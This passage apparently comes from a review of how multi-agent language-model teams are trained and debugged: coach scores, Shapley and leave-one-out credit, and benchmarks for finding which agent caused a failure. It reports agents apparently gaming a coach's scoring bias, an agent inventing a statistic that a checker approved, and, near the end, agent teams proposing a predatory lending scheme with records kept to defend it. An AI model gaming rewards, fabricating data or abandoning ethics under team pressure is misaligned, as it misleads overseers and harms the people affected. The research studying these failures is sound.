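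With AGDebugger, a developer can check this by making the orchestrator's message more specific and running the team again from that point. If the web agent now succeeds, the vague instruction was probably part of the problem, though one successful run could also be luck. Automatic methods for finding the responsible agent could save much of this work if they are accurate enough.

Consistently blaming the wrong agent does more harm than making random mistakes. When Kim and colleagues made 10% of the boat labels wrong at random, the reward models still predicted at least 91% of the labels correctly. But if someone always blames the coder for features the planner left out, collecting more of their labels reinforces the mistake. With team-level preferences, the wrong agents also get blamed in many single runs, but those errors tend to average out over enough varied runs.

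Even if the person picks an agent that can fix the problem, changing that agent's behaviour may disrupt the others. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. In the accounts team, if the shopkeeper tells the coder to add an export function, the reviewer may reject it because the specification doesn't mention exports. It would be better to tell the planner, because the coder and the reviewer both work from the planner's specification.

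## Giving each agent its own score: a coach model and Shapley values

A language model can read in seconds a run that would take a person half an hour. MAPPA, the method Li, Ren and Yan (2026) present in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, uses a strong language model as a coach that scores every agent's actions, each from 0 to 10. Researchers call scores for separate steps process rewards, as opposed to a reward for the final result.

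### A coach that reads the error messages

For each action, the coach reads the agent's role, the text the agent received, what it wrote, and any output or errors from its tools. One team did data science with three agents working in sequence. A data engineer prepared the data, a modeler trained a prediction model, and an analyst used it to make predictions. The agents passed their work on as files.

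If the data engineer doesn't save the prepared test data, the analyst's program crashes because the file doesn't exist. A shared reward would penalize all three agents. The coach has instructions to check which files the earlier agents saved, and to blame the data engineer if the test data file is missing.

However, a coach that follows the published instructions scores the analyst lower for a crash caused by an earlier agent than for the analyst's own mistake. The instructions suggest a score of 2 or 3 for code that crashed because an earlier agent failed, and 4 or 5 for code with errors of its own.

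The coach can also detect faults that cause no crash. One data engineer agent listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so the new columns would never have reached the model. The coach detected this and gave the agent 6 out of 10. It gave 8 to an agent that never solved its geometry problem, because that agent had tested one of its assumptions and corrected it. The coach receives the correct answer only when it scores the last agent's final action.

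Each agent has its own weights. For each action, training adds the action's score to the scores of the agent's later actions, then compares the total with the batch average. Since scores are never negative, an agent can raise its total by taking extra turns that achieve nothing. Limits on the number of turns keep this incentive small.

### Gains and a possible bias

Li and colleagues also trained a team of agents for competition mathematics. One agent drafted a solution, another checked it by running code, and a third gave the final answer. The agents trained on 512 old problems from the AIME, an American contest, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. Li and colleagues then tested them on 30 newer AIME problems and 32 problems from the easier AMC.

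| Model and test | Before training | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters, AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| The same model, AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| The same model, AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| The same model, data science tasks completed | 50.0% | 66.7% |

These figures come from single training runs. Li and colleagues also report the best saved version of the team for each test, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The data science test consisted of 24 attempts at six tasks, so the gain is four more successes. The mathematics agents had a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. The Qwen team learned to write less and run more code, so part of its gain may come from finishing within the limit.

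A bigger gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues compared their trained teams only with untrained ones. The experiments show that a team can learn from a coach, but they don't show that it learns more than it would from a shared reward.

With longer training, the data science team lost its gains at classification (predicting a category). Its success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.2% after 11 passes through the training tasks, then fell back to 43.8% after 21. At regression (predicting a number), its success rate rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. Before training, the coach already scored all three agents' regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than their classification work, and for the data engineer the difference grew from 1.15 to 1.67. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression.

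The agents couldn't choose their tasks, but the coach's preference can still affect their training because each score is compared with the batch average. If ordinary regression work gets a 6 and ordinary classification work a 5, training reinforces the first as above average and discourages the second as below average. The team did succeed more often at regression, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that the coach was biased. Either way, comparing each action only with others on the same kind of task would avoid the problem.

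### Dividing the result with Shapley values

Good work and useful contributions aren't always the same. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) describes two agents that both answer a problem wrongly, but one supplies a useful equation while the other gives a plausible argument that misleads its reader. In tests with a Gemma model, some messages with wrong answers reliably helped the agent combining the messages reach the right answer. Measuring a contribution means comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that contribution.

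*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes to do this with Shapley values, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose a researcher, a writer and a checker produce reports. Working alone, the researcher succeeds with probability 0.2, the writer with probability 0.3, and the checker never. The researcher and writer together succeed with probability 0.7, the researcher and checker with 0.2, the writer and checker with 0.5, and all three with 0.9.

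Now add the agents one at a time and credit each with the improvement it brings. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

| Order of joining | Researcher | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, writer, checker | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Researcher, checker, writer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Writer, researcher, checker | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Writer, checker, researcher | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
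| Checker, researcher, writer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Checker, writer, researcher | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.5** | **0.1** |

Every row adds up to 0.9, so the averages do too. For a team of $n$ agents, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[v(B + i) - v(B)\big]$$

Here $B$ is the group of agents that join before agent $i$ in a given order, $B + i$ is the same group with agent $i$ added, and $v$ is a group's probability of success. There are $n!$ possible orders.

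A simpler method, leave-one-out credit, scores each agent by how much the full team's success falls without it. Without the researcher, success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the researcher gets 0.4. The writer gets 0.7 and the checker 0.2, which brings the total to 1.3, more than the team achieved. The total is too high because leave-one-out credits each partner with the whole gain from working together. The researcher and writer together do 0.2 better than the sum of their separate results, and so do the writer and checker. Shapley values split each of these gains between the two partners.

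Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If a team has two equally good checkers and needs only one, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so both get zero credit.

Yang and colleagues chose Shapley values because the credits add up to the team's score, equally useful agents get equal credit, and agents that never affect the result get none. An agent that makes the team worse gets a negative value. For failed runs, where there is no success to divide, they propose finding the first error instead. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

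It also has a mistake in the step that divides an agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. The paper states that the rewards add up to the agent's credit, but they don't if any message gets −1. For example, if the writer has a credit of 0.5 and three messages labelled +1, +1 and −1, the formula gives them about 0.17, 0.17 and −0.17, which add up to 0.17 instead of 0.5.

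### A team without its planner

All these calculations need results from teams with an agent missing, and it isn't obvious what "missing" should mean. Yang and colleagues replay the original run up to the missing agent's first turn, then let the remaining agents continue with a fixed substitute in its place, such as silence or a frozen model.

The choice of substitute can determine an agent's score. Suppose the accounts team succeeds 90% of the time, and its coder sees only the planner's specification. If the planner is replaced with silence, the coder has nothing to work from and the team always fails, so leave-one-out gives the planner the full 0.9. If the planner is instead replaced with a frozen copy from before training, and the team still succeeds 80% of the time, the planner gets 0.1. The 0.9 measures how much the team needs a planner, while the 0.1 measures how much this planner has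 improved.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* encountered this problem with its two agents. The first proposes the reasoning and the second, the solver, gives the answer. The solver can still answer alone, but removing it leaves no answer. So only the first agent gets leave-one-out credit, and the solver trains on a mix of its results with and without the first agent.

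*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a method called SHARP on teams in which a planner gives subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. The workers get leave-one-out credit, although the paper describes it as Shapley-based. SHARP hides one worker's output and checks whether the team still gets the right answer. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so this part of the reward never penalizes it for assigning a harmful subtask. Every agent also receives the shared reward and a small reward for valid tool calls.

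With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in every role, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four tests of search and reasoning, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a similar method that uses only a shared reward. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% and 14.05% are relative improvements over the averages of several other methods, some of which involved no training. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, the score was 47.0% with no individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both. The test had 200 questions, so the gain from 47.0% to 50.8% is about eight questions.

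Even after training with SHARP, only 13% of workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The rest made no difference to whether the answer was right.

The credits are also only as accurate as the score they are computed from. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team based its answer on that. Without the worker, the team answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this as an example of a harmful worker, evidently because the answer key expected the name of a party.

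### Fair shares and training signals

A fair division of credit isn't necessarily the best training signal. The leave-one-out credits add up to 1.3, but that doesn't matter when the goal is to work out how an agent should change. The researcher's credit is the full team's success minus the success of the writer and checker alone. Nothing the researcher does affects the second number, so anything that raises its credit raises the team's success by the same amount. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting the second number, like subtracting the group mean in MAGRPO, leaves the average update unchanged. The subtraction also reduces noise if the result without the agent is a good enough baseline.

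Shapley values don't have this property, because they also count smaller teams that will never do the job. Suppose the researcher starts writing finished reports instead of notes. It now succeeds half of the time, either alone or with the checker. But the writer finds the material harder to use, so success falls to 0.6 for the researcher and writer and to 0.8 for the whole team. The researcher's Shapley value becomes

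$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8-0.5) = 0.4$$

This is up from 0.3, although the team got worse. The agent has increased its share by shrinking the total, which Yang and colleagues argue can't happen. Its leave-one-out credit correctly falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

Leave-one-out credit has had mixed results too. In the experiments with the reasoning agent and the solver, it beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, every model gained 1.0 to 2.2 points. With a different training algorithm and two models, it won four of ten comparisons, tied three and lost three. Leave-one-out credit needed more computation than the shared reward, so the comparison slightly favours it.

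### Replacing a message instead of an agent

Leave-one-out compares what an agent wrote with nothing, which is often too low a standard. Suppose the accounts team succeeds 80% of the time with a typical specification from the planner, 60% of the time with a poor one, and never without one. Leave-one-out gives the poor specification a credit of +0.6, but comparing it with the planner's typical specification would give it −0.2.

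*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this second comparison. Its method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the same agent write alternatives, and runs the rest of the team from each one. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others. As of May 2026, C3 was the only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey that explicitly estimated the value of single messages in this way.

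Suppose a planner writes two plans for a mathematics problem, and a solver writes four solutions from each. Three solutions from plan A are right, and one from plan B. The plans average 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its average minus the other's, so plan A gets +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. Each solution's credit is its score minus the average of the other three solutions from the same plan. A correct solution from plan A gets $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx +0.33$, because two of the other three were also right. The only correct solution from plan B gets +1. The solver therefore gets more credit for solving the problem from a bad plan, while the planner still learns to avoid writing bad plans.

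Chen and colleagues trained a pair of this kind, both running on a Qwen model with four billion parameters. C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO's shared reward, averaged over five training runs. These agents could write only 512 tokens at a time. When the limit was 2,048 tokens in another test, the pair scored 88.5% before any training. C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Most of C3's eight-point lead in the first test therefore probably came from learning to fit solutions within 512 tokens.

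C3 also uses fewer messages and tokens in a team of two. Eight complete runs take 16 messages, while two plans with four solutions each take 10. In the test with the longer limit, training used 120 million tokens with C3 and 214 million with MAGRPO.

Re-runs can also be used to check other kinds of scores. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four re-runs each, then compared that ranking with one from 16 fresh re-runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16 re-runs. The ranking from a critic trained on the same data to predict the results had a correlation of only 0.29. They didn't test a coach like the one in MAPPA, but its scores are predictions too. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which checks scores for single steps against re-runs of simulated household tasks, also warns against reading too much into those scores.

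The method works only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. For the accounts team, this includes the files, the agents' memories and the tools' outputs. If an agent has emailed a customer, going back to an earlier point in the text doesn't unsend the email.

### Larger teams and human judges

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of agents. There are 8 combinations for three agents, 1,024 for ten, and about $10^{90}$ for the 300 sub-agents that Kimi's orchestrator can create. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents could join, so that the number of results needed grows in proportion to the number of agents.

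Leave-one-out needs only one extra result per agent, but in SHARP it still roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. In return, the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

C3 takes a lot of compute in long runs, because it has to regenerate all the later messages for every alternative to an early one. With four alternatives per message and four re-runs of each alternative, a chain of three messages needs 60 new messages and a chain of ten needs 760.

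The credits can also become less reliable as the chain of agents gets longer. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for the first message into two halves and compared the rankings, which had a correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three, and 0.01 with ten. Their estimates of signal and noise imply that matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred re-runs per alternative in each half, instead of two. But the first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, so its alternatives were nearly equal in value and there was little to learn from ranking them.

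The larger obstacle for human feedback is that every re-run needs a score. An automatic test can provide thousands of scores, but to divide the credit among three agents just once, the shopkeeper would have to judge seven accounts programs, most of them from incomplete teams. A reward model trained on her preferences could replace her, but it would have to score programs unlike any she had compared.

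A coach model can score agents without re-running the team, but it applies its own standards unless someone gives it the shopkeeper's. If neither its instructions nor her request mentions exports, it will probably give a good score to a planner that leaves them out.

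## Finding the agent that caused a failure: Who&When and its successors

Shapley values and coach scores rate every agent in a run. When a run has failed, developers often just want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step, so they can change that agent's prompt or weights. Researchers call this task failure attribution. In its basic form, it needs only the record of the failed run, so it takes far less computation than rerunning the team with some agents removed.

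### The decisive error

Several things usually go wrong in a failed run, and many of them follow from something earlier. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it in a form equivalent to

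$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

Here $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run that would have resulted if the agent at step $i$ had acted correctly and the later steps had followed from that action. $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step $i^*$.

Suppose the shopkeeper wants to know how many shops like hers sell online, and asks a team with a researcher, a writer and a checker for a short report. A public survey puts the share at 41%. The run has five steps:

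1. The orchestrator asks the researcher for the share.
2. The researcher doesn't find the survey and invents a figure of 62%.
3. The writer bases the report on 62%.
4. The checker approves the report.
5. The orchestrator sends it to the shopkeeper.

Step 1 needed no correction. If the researcher had reported 41% at step 2, the report would have been right. If the checker had looked for a source at step 4 and sent the report back, the team would probably have succeeded too. The definition picks the earlier of these two corrections, so the decisive error is step 2 and the researcher is responsible. The writer had no reason to doubt the number it passed on.

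A mistake that a later agent repairs is not decisive, because correcting it would not change the outcome. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks for such repairs before it attributes the failure to a step.

Fault is harder to assign when one agent gives an instruction and another carries it out. In a run that Wang and colleagues discuss, the team broke a condition about a five-minute walk. The orchestrator might have failed to pass the condition on properly, or the web-browsing agent might have ignored it. When a team gets stuck in a loop, their method attributes the failure to the orchestrator if it keeps giving the same command after repeated errors, and to the other agent if that agent keeps failing while the orchestrator tries new approaches.

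### Naming the agent and naming the step

Work on automatic attribution grew quickly after Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with records of 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and several steps of reasoning. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs, with an average of about nine steps. Magentic-One, a hand-built team with a fixed orchestrator, produced the other 58, with an average of about 52 steps. Experts read each record and agreed over several rounds on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They judged what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the systems.

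The benchmark introduced three ways to ask a language model which agent caused a failure and at which step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole record and names both. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first step it labels as the error. In binary search, it picks the half of the record that seems to contain the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A run of 128 steps takes seven questions.

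Liao and colleagues list the accuracy of each method when the model doesn't know the right answer to the task:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

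The all-at-once method named the right agent about half the time but the right step in only 3 of the 58 long runs. In the short runs, no method named the right step more often than guessing would. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, by pointing to a harmless step the same agent took.

### What full records add

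The records in Who&When mostly show what the agents wrote and leave out the prompts and context they were given. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from such a record in at least 21% of the runs. For example, if the checker approves an invented figure, the record doesn't show whether it was asked to check figures or could see the researcher's sources.

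The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, so the task for its runs is to find the responsible component, such as the planning module. Each record includes the exact input to every step, the agents' prompts and tools, the system's code, and a version of the system that can be rerun.

The best method that only read the records was an agent that could look up individual steps. Using GPT-4o, it named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When it saw only the outputs, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Removing just the inputs to each step caused most of this drop, lowering accuracy to 56% and 19%.

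Even with full records, mistakes made early in a run were hard to find. The method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 52% in the last third. A bad plan may show no effect until much later, while a misreading of a web page can contradict text that is still in view.

### When catching the error was someone's job

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it, so the miss is the decisive step.

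In the example, this changes the answer. If the checker's prompt tells it to compare every figure with its source, the team can still recover after steps 2 and 3, so the failure becomes inevitable only at step 4 and the checker is responsible. If the prompt asks only for a check of spelling and layout, no agent has the job of catching the invented figure, and the researcher is responsible again. The answer therefore depends on one line in the checker's prompt, which a record without prompts leaves out.

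Taken literally, though, "inevitable" is too strict for language models. The orchestrator might have happened to question the figure at step 5, so failure was not inevitable even after the checker approved it. In practice, the people labelling a run have to decide which agents had a duty to intervene, which means judging roles as well as causes.

### How far experts disagree

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they hired three experts with at least five years of experience in AI. Each expert independently read 289 records from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, marked every step that contributed to the failure, explained why it did, and wrote what the agent should have done instead. The annotation took about 346 hours in total.

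All three experts marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%.

According to In and colleagues, this happens because a team can often reach its goal in several ways. An expert who expects the team to search the web first will see an early attempt to write code as a mistake, while one who accepts either approach won't. In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them. For the report on shops, all three experts might mark the researcher's invention, two the checker's approval, and one the orchestrator's failure to ask for a source. A developer could then check the steps in that order.

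They score models by how well their rankings match the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each model answered three times, and its ranking put the steps it named most often first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs and 0.79 on CaptainAgent's, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining three different models worked better still. In and colleagues conclude that models looked poor at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

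The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. The experts marked every step that contributed, so someone quicker to call a step a mistake would mark many that the others left out. They might still have agreed on the most important one. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose a single agent and step under a fixed definition, and they agreed fairly well before any discussion. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Ranking scores also can't be compared with accuracy, since a model gets partial credit for putting the most important step second. Still, a step-level alpha of 0.64 means that some labels in any benchmark of this kind could reasonably have been different, so a perfect score would partly reflect luck.

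Some failures have no single responsible agent. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifyMAS* that some errors appear only when one compares several agents' messages. In the accounts team, for example, the coder that writes dates in one format and the reviewer that expects another may each look correct on their own. The paper's method therefore first classifies the error in the run as a whole, then identifies one or more responsible agents.

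### The best accuracy so far

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right step in 52.7% of runs, one of the highest step accuracies on Who&When, and the right agent in 72.3%. Wang and colleagues report about 77% for the agent, but only about 45% for the step. DeFA uses a language model to work out which earlier results each step used. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it led to, and tries to determine which correction would have made the run succeed.

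In one case, the team had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. The web agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which the table ranked tenth, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The method traced the wrong count back, found that the table was correct, and identified step 16 as the error, as the experts had.

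*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the relevant steps by following how agents hand work to each other, then calls a model only once. It identified the exact step 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the best of ten earlier methods, using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. DeFA was not one of the ten, so it isn't clear whether CoLFA or DeFA is more accurate.

Other benchmarks give very different figures:

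| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 184 from Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Agent that looks up steps | 220 from TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| RecordRoute | 218 from TraceElephant | – | 27.1% |
| DeFA | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 from Who&When Pro | – | 90.9% |

The high scores at the bottom are for artificial errors. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned success into failure. This makes its labels more reliable than expert opinion, because each labeled error changed the outcome.

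But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain, using a simple linear formula. It found 91% of the inserted errors without following the reasoning in a run, but only 27% of the errors in natural failures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the natural runs had about 27 steps to choose from instead of six, and there were far fewer of them to train on.

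*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found direct evidence of such a shortcut in one part of Who&When Pro, where the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

Better language models have also helped. In the earlier table, binary search found the right step in about 14% of Who&When's runs, taking both systems together. When Deng and colleagues tried it with three models from 2026, it found the right step in 32% to 38% of runs.

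Near misses are much more common than exact hits. With one of these newer models, GLM-5.2, the all-at-once method named the exact step in only 18% of runs, but it came within one step in 47% and within three in 69%. The 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because a margin of three steps on either side covers much of a nine-step run. DeFA came within three steps in 72%, so most of its advantage comes from choosing better among neighbouring steps. A near miss is tolerable for a developer reading the record, but it matters more in training, because the neighbouring step often belongs to a different agent.

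### Testing a suspected cause by running the team again

All these methods predict what a correction would have changed. A more direct test is to make the correction and observe the result. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for an agent in a simulated environment where the same actions always have the same effects. It repeats the recorded actions up to the suspected step and checks that every observation matches the recording exactly. Then it replaces the suspected action $a$ with a corrected one, $a'$, and lets the agent continue on its own.

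The agent's choices involve chance, so a second attempt might succeed even if the correction made no difference. ReplayRCA therefore also restarts the run from the same point with the original action. This works like the placebo in a drug trial, and the effect of the correction is the difference:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{success after } a') - P(\text{success after } a)$$

The same test would work for a team if its state could be restored. Suppose the team writing the report gets ten new attempts from each starting point. Nine succeed with the true figure at step 2, while three still succeed with the invented figure because the checker sometimes notices the error. Correcting the researcher therefore raises the success rate by $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$.

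The placebo prevents the common mistake of blaming a harmless step because a retry happened to succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one leads to success. If a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time whatever happens at that step, then at least one of five independent attempts will succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$, so this criterion alone would usually count a harmless step as a cause.

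If the checker rejects the report at step 4, eight of ten attempts succeed, compared with none if it approves the report as before. The effect is 0.8, larger than the researcher's 0.6. Later steps tend to score higher in such a test because the team has fewer chances to recover after them. Rerunning the team gives better evidence about each step, but developers still have to decide whether to blame the step with the largest effect, here the checker's, or the earliest step with a clear effect, here the researcher's.

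Chen and colleagues tried a shorter test. Their method selects up to three suspect steps, reruns the system to each one, and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake. It then watches only the next three steps, because many of the failures came from the design of the whole system and the run might have failed later even if the suspicion was right. The test raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs, and hardly changed agent accuracy. They acknowledge that it shows whether a step was locally at fault but doesn't prove that correcting the step would have saved the run.

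Replay can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* used replay and inserted errors to label failed runs, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on them to find the cause of a failure. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18%.

### From attribution to training

If developers penalise the agent that an attribution method names, the method's mistakes carry over into training. At DeFA's 72% accuracy, 28 of every 100 penalties would go to an agent that the experts hadn't blamed. For instance, penalising the writer for the invented figure teaches it to leave out the researcher's genuine figures.

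As with human labels, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, and these mistakes are probably consistent. A method that misses most early errors will tend to blame whoever acted later, so a planner could keep writing bad plans while the agents that carry them out are penalized. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which studies software tasks, found another consistent error: weaker models too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault. Developers who relied on these models to clean up training data would throw away good tasks that their agents most need to practise.

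*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies failures from the record of the run, without using a model as a judge. It penalises each role by the share of that role's components that caused a failure, so a role that built four components, one of which caused a failure, gets a penalty of ¼. This penalty is one of five terms in the role's reward. Training several roles together raised accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 2.8 for training one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty is best suited to failures that leave a trace, such as a crash, and would probably miss a made-up number.

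Attribution seems safer as a source of written lessons, because people can read and correct them. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into reusable instructions for agents, its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than without them. Part of the benefit may come from the explanation of the error rather than from correctly identifying the step where it occurred.

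Human feedback can make attribution more accurate. On TraceElephant, the agent that looked up steps found the right one in 30% of runs when it knew the correct answer to the task and in 26% when it didn't. The shopkeeper's accounts program has no answer key, but her complaint about the missing export function gives similar information. Without her complaint, a coach model would miss the omission, and so would a method like Liao and colleagues', which judges success only by the original request.

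Even a correct attribution covers only part of what training needs. Correcting the researcher's step would have saved the report, but so would correcting the checker's. If training penalises only the earliest decisive error, a checker that approves everything is never penalised for missing other agents' correctable mistakes, so it has no incentive to catch them. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the researcher can invent figures without penalty as long as a checker is supposed to catch them. It would be better to train both, for instance by penalising every agent whose correction would have saved the run, or by assigning responsibility in degrees.

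A failure may also have no decisive error. If the researcher invents one figure at step 2 and the writer adds another at step 3, correcting only one agent leaves the report wrong. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) handles such cases by correcting several false claims together and rerunning the agent to see whether the answer is now right. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the blame among steps that interact. Both methods need more reruns than testing one step, and a person or an automated judge has to assess the result of each rerun.

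## Aligned agents in less aligned teams: two studies from Anthropic researchers

Developers use most human feedback to train one model at a time. They teach it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, then test it alone, although customers may later run many copies as a team. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that good behaviour often doesn't carry over to a team, because a group can lack a property that all its members have. A team of well-trained agents may therefore need further alignment. In two studies, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators tested whether good behaviour carries over by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model.

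### Better business, worse ethics

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, used 12 tasks in which the client's goals conflict with ethical behaviour. In ten, a consulting firm answers a client's request. The requests resemble real cases in which US federal agencies penalised companies for conduct such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the other two, a software team builds either a news recommender or a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

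In one consulting task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. It says its most profitable customers often include poorer households and minority communities, who refinance their loans or pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education instead. A team of agents proposed marketing loans that customers would refinance every 18 months to areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of the team's agents raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to keep records for defending the scheme to regulators.

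Seven language models from different developers graded each proposal. Their ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and their business criteria from consulting competitions. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and based the ethics score on how much misinformation the recommender showed or how many sepsis cases the treatment system missed. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

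| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the main model in the study, teams got better business results but lower ethics scores than single agents in all three settings. The ethics gap was largest in consulting, partly because single agents refused more often and refusals got nearly full marks for ethics. On the graders' original scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the difference was 2.27 points, so refusals explain about 22% of the gap. Single agents that wrote a full proposal averaged 5.75, compared with about 3.5 for teams.

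The language models might have given higher scores for cautious wording rather than good conduct. Shen and colleagues therefore paid people to rate 74 of the proposals, without telling them which came from teams, and asked them to judge what would happen if a company followed each proposal exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people also rated teams lower, but by a somewhat smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much raters would have disagreed.

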